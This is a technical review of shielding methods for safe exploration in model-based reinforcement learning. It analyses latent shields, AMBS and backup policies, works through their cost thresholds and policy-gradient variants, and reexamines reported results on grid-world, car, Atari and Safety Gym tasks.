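The two critics and the minimum come from TD3, a reinforcement learning algorithm designed to stop critics from overestimating reward. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* uses them to stop the safety critics from overestimating cost, so that the shield does not intervene too often. The smaller of two estimates is pessimistic for reward but optimistic for cost, so taking the minimum makes the shield less cautious.

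If each critic is right on average but has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, the smaller of their two estimates is too low by about 0.56 on average. On the second square of the belt, the true value is 9.88 and the cut-off is 9.17. A single critic's estimate would fall below the cut-off 24% of the time, and the smaller of the two 42% of the time. Drawing more rollouts does not average this bias out, because all the rollouts end on the same square, where each critic makes the same error every time. These figures are only illustrative, because real errors are neither perfectly normal nor independent, but the bias always favours accepting the action.

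### What the cost cut-off lets through

The test labels each rollout "safe" or "unsafe" and then counts the labels. This works differently for hazards that occur before the rollout ends than for those that occur after.

Suppose the proposed action leads to a 50% chance of a violation at step 10. Step 10 is inside the rollout, so the random latent states determine whether each rollout contains the violation, and about half of the 512 rollouts do. The safe share is therefore about 0.5, and the shield rejects the action.

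Suppose the same 50% hazard lies at step 20. Every rollout ends at step 15, before the outcome is known, so the critic returns the expected cost, which is slightly below $0.5\,C$. This is under the cut-off of about $0.917\,C$, so all 512 rollouts count as safe and the shield accepts an action that will cause a violation half the time. A final state counts as unsafe only if its value is at least about $0.917\,C$, which corresponds to a violation risk of at least about 92%. The first Atari version used $\gamma = 0.999$, which raises the cut-off to $0.971\,C$ and the required risk to about 97%.

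Beyond the imagination horizon, then, the test responds only to violations that are almost certain. The conveyor belt is the ideal case for a critic because the robot cannot get off it. On a stretch of road where half of all cars crash, the test would not detect the danger until the crash was within 15 steps, when it might be too late to brake. Goodall and Belardinelli require the critics to capture the expected costs accurately, but they do not discuss this problem, which even a perfect critic has. This conclusion follows from the published formulas, not from an experiment, and a program that departs from those formulas could behave differently.

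A similar problem can occur inside the rollout when the latent state leaves it unclear whether a violation has occurred. Suppose the cost predictor outputs 9.5 at step 14, corresponding to a 95% chance of a violation. Discounting reduces this to 9.14, just under the cut-off of 9.17, so the rollout counts as safe if all the other terms are zero. Violations that last for several steps are easier to detect because their costs add up. In the earlier example of a laser that is certain to hit at step 7, 8 or 9, three predictions of 3.33 give a discounted total of about 9.8, above the cut-off. If the predictor output 3.1 each time, the total would be 9.1 and the shield would miss the hit.

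The cut-off also has the advantage of ignoring small errors that a learned cost predictor makes on safe states. A rollout whose stray costs add up to 3 still counts as entirely safe. The shield could instead average the rollouts' costs, divide by $C$, and compare the result with $\Delta$. For the 50% hazard at step 20, the result would be just under 0.5, far above the tolerance of 0.1, so the shield would reject the action. But stray costs of 3 per rollout would also cause a rejection, because they would count as a 30% risk. Averaging would therefore work only with much better calibrated predictions.

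*ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) treats risk as a quantity that can accumulate. It adds a risk budget to the agent's state and uses a learned cost critic to shield the policy's action probabilities. The method is model-free, so it does not use imagined rollouts.

The published AMBS formula has another peculiarity, which makes the test stricter. It discounts the costs inside the rollout according to how far away they are, but adds the critic's value at full weight. The critic discounts only from the end of the rollout, so its value should be multiplied by $\gamma^{H-1}$, or about 0.96 for $H = 15$. Without this factor, an accurate critic brings the total to at least the cut-off for a violation that is certain to occur up to 29 steps after the end of the rollout, so the test covers 44 steps instead of the intended 30. The omission has little effect on uncertain violations,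 because a 50% chance of a violation still has a value of only about half the cut-off.

### The computing cost of a decision

With $m = 512$ and $H = 15$, each AMBS decision takes 7,680 steps in the latent space. Each step runs the recurrent network, the prior, the task policy and the prediction heads. The two critics then evaluate the 512 final states. A graphics processor can advance the 512 rollouts in parallel, so the waiting time depends mainly on the 15 sequential steps.

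| Method and task | Rollouts or paths | Steps in each | Model steps per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded prescience shielding, Atari with 18 actions | up to 1,889,568 | 5 | up to about 2 million |
| Approximate bounded prescience shielding, grid world | 20 | 2 | 40 |
| Approximate bounded prescience shielding, car | 10 | 6 | 60 |
| AMBS, Atari | 512 | 15 | 7,680 |

The 2 million steps in the top row are a worst case, and they run in the simulator, not a latent space. Bounded prescience shielding needs only five steps when the policy's own path is safe. In the car task, He and colleagues let the simulator-based shield choose among four fixed levels of acceleration, and it simulated 1,024 trajectories at every time step. They state that their own shield needed only 20 trajectories, although their table of settings lists 10 for this task.

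AMBS adds a lot of computation to training. If the test runs at every interaction, the shield performs 7,680 latent steps each time, or about 77 billion over 10 million interactions. The train ratio is 64, which in Dreamer normally means that the agent replays 64 stored steps for each new step in the environment. A 15-step rollout from each of these gives 960 latent steps for training the task policy. The shield performs eight times as many, although each takes less computation because the shield does not have to compute gradients. Goodall and Belardinelli could still apply AMBS throughout training, whereas they considered bounded prescience shielding too unwieldy for that.

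### Following only the task policy's likely actions

Both latent tests simulate the actions that the task policy is likely to take, which makes a longer horizon feasible. With 18 actions and 15 steps, there are about $7 \times 10^{18}$ possible action sequences, too many for any computer to check. The precision of a sampled estimate depends on the number of samples rather than the number of possible sequences. He and colleagues add that there is no reason to use the shield's computation to correct actions that the agent will hardly ever choose.

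After the proposed action, the rollouts follow the task policy without a shield, although in reality the shield checks every later action too. For example, if a car is ten steps from a red light and its task policy has not learned to brake, the car runs the light in nearly every rollout. The shield then rejects the current action even if the car could continue for another five steps and still stop comfortably. The shield therefore tends to intervene early, and the agent may have trouble exploring states from which only a careful policy would be safe.

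The shield can also make the opposite error. A skilled task policy might drive at full speed towards a cliff and brake at the last moment every time. If the world model predicts this correctly, nearly all rollouts are safe and the shield accepts the action. But the rollouts do not show whether the backup policy could still save the car if the brakes responded a little late. Bounded prescience shielding does not measure this safety margin either, since it requires only one safe path.

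A policy often becomes nearly deterministic as training progresses. If the world model is also confident about what happens next, the 512 rollouts are almost identical and cover very few alternatives. He and colleagues added noise to the simulated actions to sample a wider range of trajectories. They call the amount small, but their settings list a variance of 0.3 for exploration noise. If the shield used the same value, the standard deviation was about 0.55, which is large for a car whose acceleration ranges from −1 to 1. The estimate would then be based on clumsier driving than the actual policy's, which would make the shield more cautious. AMBS does not add this noise.

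Another approach, used by RECREG, is to simulate the proposed action followed by the backup policy, to estimate whether the backup policy can still prevent a violation. The shield would let the car continue towards the red light while the backup policy could still stop it, and would override the reckless driver once braking became unreliable. The result depends on how good the backup policy is. An untrained one cannot stop the car from anywhere, so the shield would reject nearly every action. Goodall and Belardinelli also build their shield around a backup policy in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*. They model the dynamics with Gaussian processes, which also estimate the uncertainty of their predictions, and derive a provable lower bound on safety for continuous systems with initially unknown dynamics.

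## The backup action and its effect on learning

When the shield rejects an action, the agent must take a backup action instead. That action determines whether the rejection prevents an accident. It also affects what the agent learns, because the agent trains on the resulting experience.

### Trying the other actions

When the first latent shield (He et al.) rejects an action, it tries the other available actions until it finds one with a safe rollout. If there is none, the agent acts at random. In the grid world, the agent can move in four directions or stay still, so the shield has at most four alternatives to try.

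Taken literally, this rule tests the replacement much less strictly than the original action. Suppose an alternative has a 60% chance of a violation. A single rollout would be safe 40% of the time, and one safe rollout is enough for the shield to accept the action. If the task policy had proposed the same action, it would pass only if at most 3 of 20 rollouts were unsafe, given the listed threshold of 0.15. That would happen about once in 21,000 tests. The search also stops at the first action that passes, which may be neither the safest nor the most rewarding. He and colleagues mention a better option, choosing the safe action that the task policy ranks highest, but they did not use it. In the car task, acceleration is continuous, so "all the other actions" is an infinite set, and the paper does not explain how the shield searches it.

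The random fallback also discards information, because when every action looks dangerous, some usually look less dangerous than others. When no action meets the safety threshold, the shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) permits only actions whose estimated safety is within a small margin of the best available. That shield can score every action because its model is finite and the possible transitions are known in advance, but a latent shield could apply the same rule to its rollout counts.

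A shield can also consider reward when choosing the backup action. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) intervenes when an action turns out to be unsafe within the next $N$ steps. It then simulates a game in which the agent maximises reward and the shield plays against it, and the robot takes the best action in that game. The method stores its action values in a table, which limits it to small problems.

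### A backup policy trained in imagination

AMBS doesn't search for a replacement. It draws one from a backup policy, a second network that trains alongside the task policy inside the world model. Goodall and Belardinelli train it with the same algorithm as the task policy and give it its own critic, but it ignores reward and minimises predicted cost:

$$\min_{\pi_{\text{safe}}}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{safe}},\,p_\theta}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \hat\gamma^{\,t-1}\hat c_t\Big]$$

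Here $p_\theta$ is the world model, $\hat c_t$ the predicted cost, and $\hat\gamma$ the predicted discount. If an engineer already knows a good emergency response, such as braking a car, the shield can use that instead.

Unlike bounded safety, this objective depends on the discounted total cost, not only on whether a violation occurs. With $C = 10$, the backup policy chooses one certain violation now, at a cost of 10, over a 30% chance of five violations in a row, at an expected cost of about 15. Discounting also favours later violations. With $\gamma = 0.997$, a certain violation 200 steps away has a discounted cost of about 5.5, so the backup policy would choose it over a 60% chance of a single violation now, which has an expected cost of 6. In the version of RECREG for small, finite environments, Goodall and Belardinelli avoid this by giving every violating trajectory the same cost, whenever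 the violation occurs. Minimising that cost is equivalent to maximising the probability of staying safe.

### The shield does not check the replacement

The rollouts in the AMBS test simulate only the task policy. If the task policy's plan looks too dangerous, the agent executes the backup policy's action without simulating it, so the backup action may be just as dangerous or more so.

In Seaquest, for example, if the submarine is nearly out of oxygen and no diver is within reach, staying underwater and surfacing both break the safety rule. The shield rejects the proposed action, but the backup policy can't avoid a violation either.

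Goodall and Belardinelli (2024) state that after a rejection the agent remains safe if the backup policy has converged. This condition is too weak. A converged policy minimises cost, but from a state like the one in Seaquest the minimum is not zero. The policy also converges inside the world model, so it may rely on an escape that exists only in the model. Early in training, the condition isn't met because the policy hasn't yet converged.

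The shield could run a second set of rollouts for the backup policy and choose whichever plan looks safer. This would roughly double the computation when the shield rejects an action and add none when the proposed action passes.

The backup policy also takes control for only one step at a time. The task policy then proposes the next action, and if that action passes the check, the backup policy's manoeuvre ends. However, the backup policy's critic estimates costs as if the backup policy stayed in control.

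RECREG checks the backup policy before the agent needs it. It accepts an action $a$ at step $t$ only if

$$\Pr\big(\text{a violation ever occurs} \,\big|\, a \text{ now, then } \pi_{\text{safe}}\big) < \epsilon_t, \qquad \sum_t \epsilon_t \le \epsilon$$

If the agent starts in a state from which the backup policy is safe enough, each accepted action keeps the backup policy's risk low on average, although an unlucky transition can still lead to a state where that risk is higher. The thresholds $\epsilon_t$ add up to the total risk $\epsilon$ that the user tolerates. Goodall and Belardinelli prove that the shielded agent stays within this total if the test is exact.

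Limiting the total risk over an episode leaves a very small allowance per step. One option is to divide the total evenly, so an episode of 1,000 steps with a total risk of 5% allows 0.005% per step, or one in 20,000. Five hundred rollouts can't reliably distinguish such a risk from one twenty times larger. The safety guarantees claimed for the deep-learning variant built on DreamerV3 are conditional on the model being correctly calibrated.

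### When the shield blocks the experience that would correct it

The random fallback that He and colleagues use still gives the agent some varied experience even if an untrained classifier labels every state unsafe. A more local mistake may last longer. If the classifier wrongly labels one corridor of the grid unsafe, the shield turns the agent away at the entrance, so the agent collects few or no examples from inside that could correct the label. If the classifier wrongly labels a dangerous square safe, the agent enters it and commits a violation, and the record of that violation corrects the label.

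He and colleagues' remedy is a shield introduction schedule, which keeps the shield off at first and then phases it in. They describe the rule as enabling the shield once the violation loss stops falling, but the schedules they list use fixed episode counts:

| Task | Shield off | Phased in | Always on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world (500 steps per episode) | first 10 episodes | every third episode up to episode 20, then every other episode up to 30 | after 30 episodes |
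| Car (20 steps per episode) | first 60 episodes | no phase-in | after 60 episodes |

In the car task, the agent acted at random in the first 50 of these episodes. In the grid world, it ran without a shield in about 22 of the first 30 episodes, or roughly 11,000 steps.

To test the schedule, He and colleagues trained five agents with it and five without it on the fixed grid, and compared their rewards over the first 100 episodes. Both groups started at about the same level, and the agents with the schedule then consistently earned more. This fits the explanation that early shielding interferes with learning, but the comparison covers only reward in one simple environment. It doesn't show how many extra violations the agents committed while the shield was off, which is the schedule's obvious drawback. The reward curves may also exaggerate the benefit, because the algorithm replaces the reward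 with a punishment whenever the shield intervenes, and He and colleagues don't specify whether the curves include these punishments. If they do, an agent with more interventions would score lower even if it reached just as many targets.

Brorholt and colleagues address the same problem by tracking how uncertain the model is. Their shield keeps a lower and an upper bound on each transition probability, and the bounds move closer together as data accumulates. In their example, an action has between a 10% and a 30% chance of reaching an unsafe state, and the highest acceptable risk is 20%. A robust shield uses the upper bound and blocks the action. An optimistic shield uses the lower bound and allows it, which lets the agent gather the missing data at some risk. Brorholt and colleagues warn that a shield that is too conservative may stop exploration altogether. A latent shield can estimate the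 same 20% risk for a situation it has seen a thousand times and for one it has never seen, so it would need a separate measure of uncertainty to be robust or optimistic in this way.

### Punishing overridden actions

He and colleagues replace the environment's reward with a negative one whenever a violation occurs or the shield intervenes, because an override protects the agent but does not by itself teach the task policy to propose a different action. The world model's reward predictor learns to predict these punishments, and the task policy, which trains on predicted rewards, learns to avoid the actions that cause them. If this works, the shield intervenes less often over time. The practice comes from classical shielding, but He and colleagues were the first to apply it to a Dreamer agent. Their table of settings does not list the size of the punishment.

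Penalizing the agent for blocked actions lets the shield's mistakes affect the task policy. If the classifier wrongly flags a safe corridor as unsafe, the agent receives a penalty for trying to enter it and may keep avoiding it after the classifier has improved.

It is also unclear which action should receive the punishment. Suppose the agent proposes moving right into a red square and the shield moves it up instead. As printed, the algorithm by He and colleagues stores the proposed action with the observation that followed. The punishment then correctly applies to moving right, but the world model learns that moving right can take the agent up. If the algorithm stored the executed action instead, the world model would learn the correct dynamics, but the punishment would apply to moving up, which was the safe choice.

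The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends that, under a shield, the critic learn from the executed action as well as the unsafe proposed one. Storing both actions would solve the problem, since the world model could train on the executed action and the punishment could apply to the proposed one. The printed algorithm may differ from the program that He and colleagues ran.

### Two policies fight for control

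AMBS does not penalise the task policy when the shield overrides it. It stores the reward that the environment returned, and it trains the policy in imagined rollouts that have no shield. In those rollouts the policy can pass through a hazard and collect the reward on the other side. Being stopped by the shield in the real environment does not change the policy's training objective, so the policy keeps proposing the same route.

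This does little harm if unsafe behaviour also loses reward, as it often does in Atari games. In Safety Gym, a robot earns 1 point for reaching a goal and loses nothing for crossing a hazardous area. If the direct route through the hazard takes 10 steps and the detour takes 30, the discounted rewards are about 0.97 and 0.91. This small difference is enough for the task policy to learn the route through the hazard.

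Goodall and Belardinelli describe a cycle in which the task policy drives the robot towards the hazard, the shield intervenes, and the backup policy brakes. At the next step the task policy drives forward again. Control keeps switching between the two policies, and the robot follows neither the short route nor the safe one. Goodall and Belardinelli suspect that this explains why the returns of unmodified AMBS varied so much in Safety Gym, though they did not test the explanation separately.

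The look-ahead test can make the deadlock worse. Even an action that begins a safe detour may fail the test, because the task policy soon steers the simulated robot back towards the hazard.

### Three ways to put safety into the policy gradient

Goodall and Belardinelli's 2024 remedy is to give the task policy information about cost while it trains. They modify the policy gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the network. In its basic form it is

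$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{task}}}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H} G_t\,\nabla\log\pi_{\text{task}}(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

Here $G_t$ is the return, the discounted reward from step $t$ onwards. Actions followed by high returns become more likely.

**Penalty critic (PENL).** This method subtracts the expected cost from the return:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{task}}}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H} \big(G_t - \alpha\, G^C_t\big)\nabla\log\pi_{\text{task}}(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

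The term $G^C_t$ is the discounted cost from step $t$ onwards, which a critic helps to estimate, and the coefficient $\alpha$ is 1. In the example above, three steps inside the hazard incur a cost of about 30, while the shorter route gains only 0.06. The actual ratio differs because DreamerV3 rescales returns before using them and the cost critic has a similar rescaling, but the detour should now score much higher than the shorter route.

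**Probabilistic logic policy gradient (PLPG).** Wen-Chi Yang and colleagues devised this method for safety one step ahead, and Goodall and Belardinelli extend it to bounded safety. It multiplies the return by a ratio of two probabilities. The numerator is the probability that the backup policy stays safe after action $a_t$, and the denominator is the same probability before the choice of action. A reckless action makes the ratio small, so the reward it earns hardly reinforces it. To calculate the ratio, they treat the exponential of a negative cost as a probability, which gives

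$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{task}}}\Big[\sum_{t} \big(\mathrm{sg}(e^{\delta_t})\,G_t - \alpha\,G^C_t\big)\nabla\log\pi_{\text{task}}(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

$$\delta_t = c(s_t,a_t) + V^{\text{safe}}_C(s_{t+1}) - V^{\text{safe}}_C(s_t)$$

$V^{\text{safe}}_C$ is the expected cost under the backup policy, $\mathrm{sg}$ means that training treats the weight as a constant, and $\alpha$ is 0.8. A violation must count as $-C$ in $\delta_t$ but as $+C$ in $G^C_t$. If it counted as $+10$ in both, a violation that was certain to happen would multiply the return by about 22,000 instead of reducing it almost to zero.

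The exponential is also a poor approximation of the probability. Suppose an action raises the backup policy's risk of a single violation from 0 to 10%. The true ratio is 0.9, but the expected cost changes from 0 to −1, so the formula gives $e^{-1} \approx 0.37$. If the risk rises to 50%, the true ratio is 0.5 and the formula gives 0.007. Unless the program rescales these costs, the method is much more cautious than its derivation suggests.

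**Counterexample-guided policy optimisation (COPT).** In formal verification, a counterexample is a trajectory that breaks the required property. COPT looks for such trajectories among the imagined rollouts and reduces the influence of the reward they earned:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{task}}}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H} \big(\mathrm{sg}(1-W_t)\,G_t - \alpha\,G^C_t\big)\nabla\log\pi_{\text{task}}(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

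$$W_t = \frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(-\tfrac{1}{\kappa}(\mathrm{cost}(s_t)-\gamma^{n-1}C)\big)}$$

The weight $W_t$ rises smoothly from near 0 to near 1 as the cost of the rollout passes the cut-off $\gamma^{n-1}C$, and $\kappa$ controls how gradual the rise is. The weight is meant to scale the reward gradient of a counterexample to zero, but the published value $\kappa = 10$ makes the transition very gradual. For a 15-step rollout with $C = 10$, the cut-off is about 9.6. A safe rollout keeps 72% of its return, and a rollout with one violation still keeps 49%. This share falls to about 12% after three violating steps and 2% after five. With these settings, COPT mostly suppresses rollouts that stay in a hazard for several steps, and relies on the penalty term to discourage brief violations.

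Both weighting methods can also make the agent learn less from bad actions. Many implementations replace $G_t$ with an advantage, which is negative when an action turns out worse than expected. Scaling a negative advantage towards zero weakens the push away from that action. The penalty term, which PLPG and COPT both keep, has to make up for this.

The three methods performed similarly in short Safety Gym runs and differed mainly in their stability over longer training, which the next section covers. All three should also reduce the number of overrides, because the task policy simulated in the look-ahead test would then avoid hazards on its own.

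### Training one policy under a cost constraint

If the task policy has to learn about cost anyway, one could drop the overrides and train a single policy to maximise reward subject to a limit on cost:

$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi) < d$$

$J$ is the expected discounted reward, $J_C$ the expected discounted cost, and $d$ the limit. As, Usmanova and colleagues did this in 2022 with LAMBDA, which optimises a constrained policy in a Bayesian world model, one that represents uncertainty about its own parameters. SafeDreamer, by Huang, Ji and colleagues, brought constrained training to DreamerV3 in 2023. Goodall and Belardinelli compare AMBS with a similar agent, a DreamerV3 with an augmented Lagrangian. It subtracts cost from reward with an adjustable weight $\lambda$, and after each update changes the weight according to

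$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\ \lambda_k + \mu_k\,(J_C(\pi)-d)\big)$$

If the policy exceeds the cost limit, $\lambda$ rises and training puts more weight on reducing cost. Once the policy is within the limit, $\lambda$ falls and training puts more weight on reward.

The penalty critic does much the same thing with a fixed weight, so a shielded agent that uses it differs from the Lagrangian agent in its penalty as well as its shield. In Safety Gym, the penalty critic had a weight of 1 and a violation cost of 10. The Lagrangian agent started with a weight of 0.01 and a violation cost of 1, so its initial penalty was 1,000 times smaller before rescaling. How quickly that penalty grew depends on $\mu_k$. At the listed starting value of $5\times10^{-9}$, $\lambda$ would barely change, but the printed update rule raises $\mu_k$ to 1 after the first step. If the shielded agent commits fewer violations,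 its larger initial penalty may account for some of the difference.

Constrained training does not check each action before the agent executes it. Its limit applies to the average, and with $d = 1$, a violation cost of 1 and $\gamma = 0.997$, a policy could commit a violation every 333 steps indefinitely and only just reach the limit. Nothing intervenes when a policy that is safe on average is about to crash, or when the policy has not yet learned to be safe. But the agent always executes the action its policy chose, so the policy trains on the consequences of its own decisions. No second policy takes control, and no decision requires hundreds of rollouts.

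A shield can protect the agent while the task policy is still unsafe, but it requires that extra computation and slows learning. Shields that simply reject actions also lack the convergence guarantees of standard policy gradient methods, as Goodall and Belardinelli note. AMBS takes its replacement actions from a learned policy, although a shield's protection is not supposed to depend on one.

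## What the experiments on grid worlds, Atari and Safety Gym measured

Between 2021 and 2024, latent shielding was tested by its developers in four studies, first on a grid world and a simulated car, then on Atari games, and finally on simulated robots. In every task, the shielded agents committed fewer violations during training than the main unshielded baseline, with reductions of 8% to 97%, though they still committed more than a thousand in every task except the car task.

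Each unsafe time step counts as one violation, so a robot that spends 20 steps in a hazardous area adds 20 violations. A lower count can mean fewer accidents or shorter ones.

### The grid world and the cliff

In the grid world, the agent earns 100 points for reaching one of the randomly placed black targets. It loses 40 points for entering a red square, 10 for standing still, and 1 for any other step. He et al. (2021) used one version with a fixed grid and another with procedurally generated grids.

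In the car task, Cliff Driver, a car starts at rest 10 units from the edge of a cliff and has 20 steps to get as close as it can. The reward for each step rises towards 1 as the car nears the edge, and falling off brings a penalty of 5. At each step there is a 10% chance, or 50% in a harder version, that the car repeats its previous action instead of taking the new one.

He and colleagues compared their agent with Dreamer without a shield, Dreamer with the simulator-based bounded prescience shield, and constrained policy optimisation (CPO), an older method that limits expected cost during training and learns no world model. They trained five agents of each kind from different random seeds. The averages were:

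| Task | Measure | Latent shield | No shield | Simulator-based shield | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed grid | Test reward | 15,067 | 13,148 | 12,468 | −2,925 |
| | Test violations per episode | 0.30 | 2.25 | 0 | 13.43 |
| | Training violations | 1,262 | 2,306 | 0 | 16,455 |
| Procedural grid | Test reward | 8,084 | 6,825 | 1,938 | −1,588 |
| | Test violations per episode | 4.50 | 33.7 | 0 | 19.60 |
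| | Training violations | 14,018 | 15,309 | 0 | 18,705 |
| Car, 10% sticking | Test reward | 8.57 | 10.76 | 10.50 | 7.56 |
| | Test violations per episode | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.40 |
| | Training violations | 58.2 | 90.0 | 24.0 | 973 |
| Car, 50% sticking | Test reward | 8.10 | 6.63 | 7.10 | 6.44 |
| | Test violations per episode | 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.22 | 0.48 |
| | Training violations | 91.8 | 157.6 | 80.4 | 3,126 |

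On the fixed grid, the latent shield reduced violations by 87% in testing and 45% in training. The difference in training violations is about 2.7 times its standard error, so it is probably not due to chance. The shielded agents also earned 1,919 more points per episode. Avoided penalties account for only about 78 of these points, so the agents must have reached about 18 more targets per episode. It isn't clear why, but the violation loss or the punishments for overridden actions may have helped the agents learn.

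On the procedural grid, the shield again reduced test violations by 87%, but it reduced training violations by only 8%. The difference of 1,291 training violations could easily be chance, because the standard deviations across agents were 1,852 with the shield and 4,686 without it. The shield probably helped less in training partly because it was off for most of the first 30 episodes. The world model also had to learn to predict violations on layouts that kept changing, and it had finished training by the time of testing. Here avoided penalties account for almost all of the gain in reward, 1,168 of 1,259 points.

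He and colleagues report that the latent shield averaged 0.30 test violations on the fixed grid, with a standard deviation of 0.76. That standard deviation must describe the variation between test episodes rather than between the five agents, because five non-negative numbers that average 0.30 can have a standard deviation of at most 0.67. The paper doesn't give the number of test episodes, so a reader cannot calculate the uncertainty of the average.

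The simulator-based shield allowed no violations on either grid. The grid world is an easy case for it because the agent can always stand still. Every safe square therefore has a safe action, and looking one step ahead is enough if the predictions are exact. The latent shield looked two steps ahead and still allowed violations, so its errors on these grids came from the learned model, the small number of rollouts, or the time it spent switched off, rather than from too short a horizon.

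Perfect safety came with lower reward, especially on the procedural grid. Agents with the simulator-based shield averaged 1,938 points there, with a large standard deviation of 3,552, while agents without a shield averaged 6,825.

In the milder version of Cliff Driver, the unshielded agents never fell off the cliff during testing, so the latent shield had no falls to prevent. Average reward was 20% lower with the shield, but the difference was smaller than the standard deviations of about 3 points. During training, the shield reduced violations by 35%. This probably understates its effect while it was on, because the count includes the 60 episodes before He and colleagues enabled it. For example, if the shielded and unshielded agents had each committed 40 violations in those episodes, their later counts would be 18 and 50, a reduction of 64%.

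The latent shield did best relative to the simulator-based one when the controls stuck half the time. It had slightly fewer test violations, 0.18 per episode against 0.22, and a higher reward. He and colleagues suggest that their world model captures randomness better. The simulator-based shield needs to find only one safe path, which is poor evidence of safety when the car may not respond to the next command. But the simulator-based shield was also limited to four fixed accelerations. The differences are small compared with the spread in rewards, which had standard deviations of 5 and 9.5. During training, the simulator-based shield allowed fewer violations, 80 against 92.

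The 2021 shield looked only two or six steps ahead, so these results are not evidence that shielding works with longer rollouts. Goodall and Belardinelli later wrote that it looked 15 steps ahead, but that figure is wrong.

CPO is a weak baseline here. It earned negative rewards in both grid worlds, even though He and colleagues trained it for twice as long as the other agents there and five times as long in the car task. The longer training also inflates its violation counts. If the counts cover all of that training, CPO averaged about 9,350 violations on the procedural grid over the same number of steps in which the latent-shielded agents committed 14,018. That would make CPO safer during training on that grid, though it hardly learned the task.

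### Two Atari studies with one run per agent

*Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* tested the first shield with safety critics in 2023. It used DreamerV2, the predecessor of DreamerV3, on two games for 40 million frames each. With the shield, violations on Assault fell from 11,726 to 8,579 (27%), and the best episode score rose from 34,753 to 57,504. On Seaquest, violations fell from 15,697 to 4,889 (69%), but the best score also fell, from 11,400 to 7,040. Each figure comes from a single training run. Goodall and Belardinelli called the results "far from complete", partly because researchers usually train Atari agents for 200 million frames.

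Later in 2023, Goodall and Belardinelli tested AMBS with DreamerV3 on five games, again for 40 million frames, or 10 million decisions at four frames each. Under the safety rules for Assault, the agent must not get hit or overheat its weapon. In the basketball game DoubleDunk, the player must stay in bounds and must not shoot before clearing the ball. In the racing game Enduro, the car must not crash, and in KungFuMaster the fighter must not lose energy or a life. The emulator repeated the previous action with 25% probability, which made the games less predictable.

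The comparison included DreamerV3 alone, DreamerV3 with the augmented Lagrangian, and two agents that learn no world model, Rainbow and the Implicit Quantile Network (IQN). In the table, each cell gives the number of violations during training, followed by the best episode score:

| Game | DreamerV3 | AMBS | Lagrangian | IQN | Rainbow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 18,745 / 14,738 | 12,638 / 44,467 | 16,802 / 19,832 | 24,462 / 9,959 | 24,019 / 9,632 |
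| DoubleDunk | 877,499 / 24 | 66,248 / 24 | 359,018 / 24 | 188,363 / 24 | did not converge |
| Enduro | 167,933 / 2,369 | 132,147 / 2,367 | 174,217 / 2,365 | 129,012 / 2,375 | 108,000 / 2,383 |
| KungFuMaster | 427,476 / 97,000 | 10,936 / 117,200 | 567,559 / 97,200 | 284,909 / 51,600 | 612,762 / 59,500 |
| Seaquest | 73,641 / 4,860 | 40,147 / 145,550 | 64,679 / 1,940 | 53,516 / 34,150 | 67,101 / 1,900 |

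Compared with plain DreamerV3, AMBS reduced violations by 97% on KungFuMaster, 92% on DoubleDunk, 45% on Seaquest, 33% on Assault and 21% on Enduro. Each agent was run only once, so there are no error bars. The Lagrangian agent, whose penalty should have reduced violations, committed 33% more than plain DreamerV3 on KungFuMaster, which gives a rough idea of how much results can vary for other reasons. Noise of this kind could plausibly explain the reductions of 21% and 33%, but almost certainly not those of 92% and 97%.

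The two studies can also be compared on Assault, because they used the same rule and number of frames. DreamerV2 without a shield committed 11,726 violations, while DreamerV3 with a shield committed 12,638. DreamerV2 also earned a higher best score than unshielded DreamerV3. Other settings may have differed, but the choice of agent, or the random seed, seems to have affected violations on this game about as much as the shield did. The Seaquest counts are not comparable, because the earlier rule let the submarine surface with a diver only when it was low on oxygen or had six divers on board, while the later rule let it surface with a diver at any time.

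The shield failed most clearly on Enduro, where the agent committed a violation about every 76 decisions, or every five seconds of play. IQN and Rainbow, which have no safety mechanism, both committed fewer violations and had slightly higher best scores. Goodall and Belardinelli suggest that DreamerV3 may not suit this game. If so, a shield that relies on DreamerV3's model would have the same weakness as the policy it is supposed to correct.

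Goodall and Belardinelli set the shield's tolerance at a 10% chance of a violation within 30 steps. If violations were independent and equally likely at every step, this would allow about 35,000 violations in 10 million decisions. AMBS stayed below this number on Assault and KungFuMaster and exceeded it on the other three games, by a factor of almost four on Enduro. These counts don't prove that the shield exceeded its tolerance on those three games. Crashes may last several steps, so the chance that any particular 30 steps contain one is lower than the count suggests, and the count includes the early period when the model had learned very little. Even so, a 10% tolerance is loose for a program that makes 15 decisions a second.

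### A baseline that had little reason to improve

Goodall and Belardinelli considered the Lagrangian agent the most meaningful baseline because it also uses DreamerV3 and has access to the costs. They used settings from a different benchmark, Safety Gym, and acknowledged that the agent may need more tuning.

The cost limit partly explains the Lagrangian method's poor performance. The agent had to keep its expected discounted cost below about 9.1, with a cost of 10 per violation and a discount factor of 0.997. If violations are evenly spread, a policy can meet this limit while committing one every 365 steps, or about 27,000 over the whole run. On Assault, plain DreamerV3 committed 18,745, so it already satisfied the constraint on average, and the Lagrangian method gave the agent almost no incentive to be safer.

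On the other four games, the agent exceeded its limit by factors of 2 to 21 because the penalty was too weak or grew too slowly. AMBS clearly did better than this Lagrangian agent, but one with a lower limit and a stronger initial penalty might have come closer.

### Best scores can mislead

The two Atari studies report the highest score from any episode in the run, so a single exceptional game can determine the result. If two agents have the same average score, the less consistent one will usually have the higher maximum.

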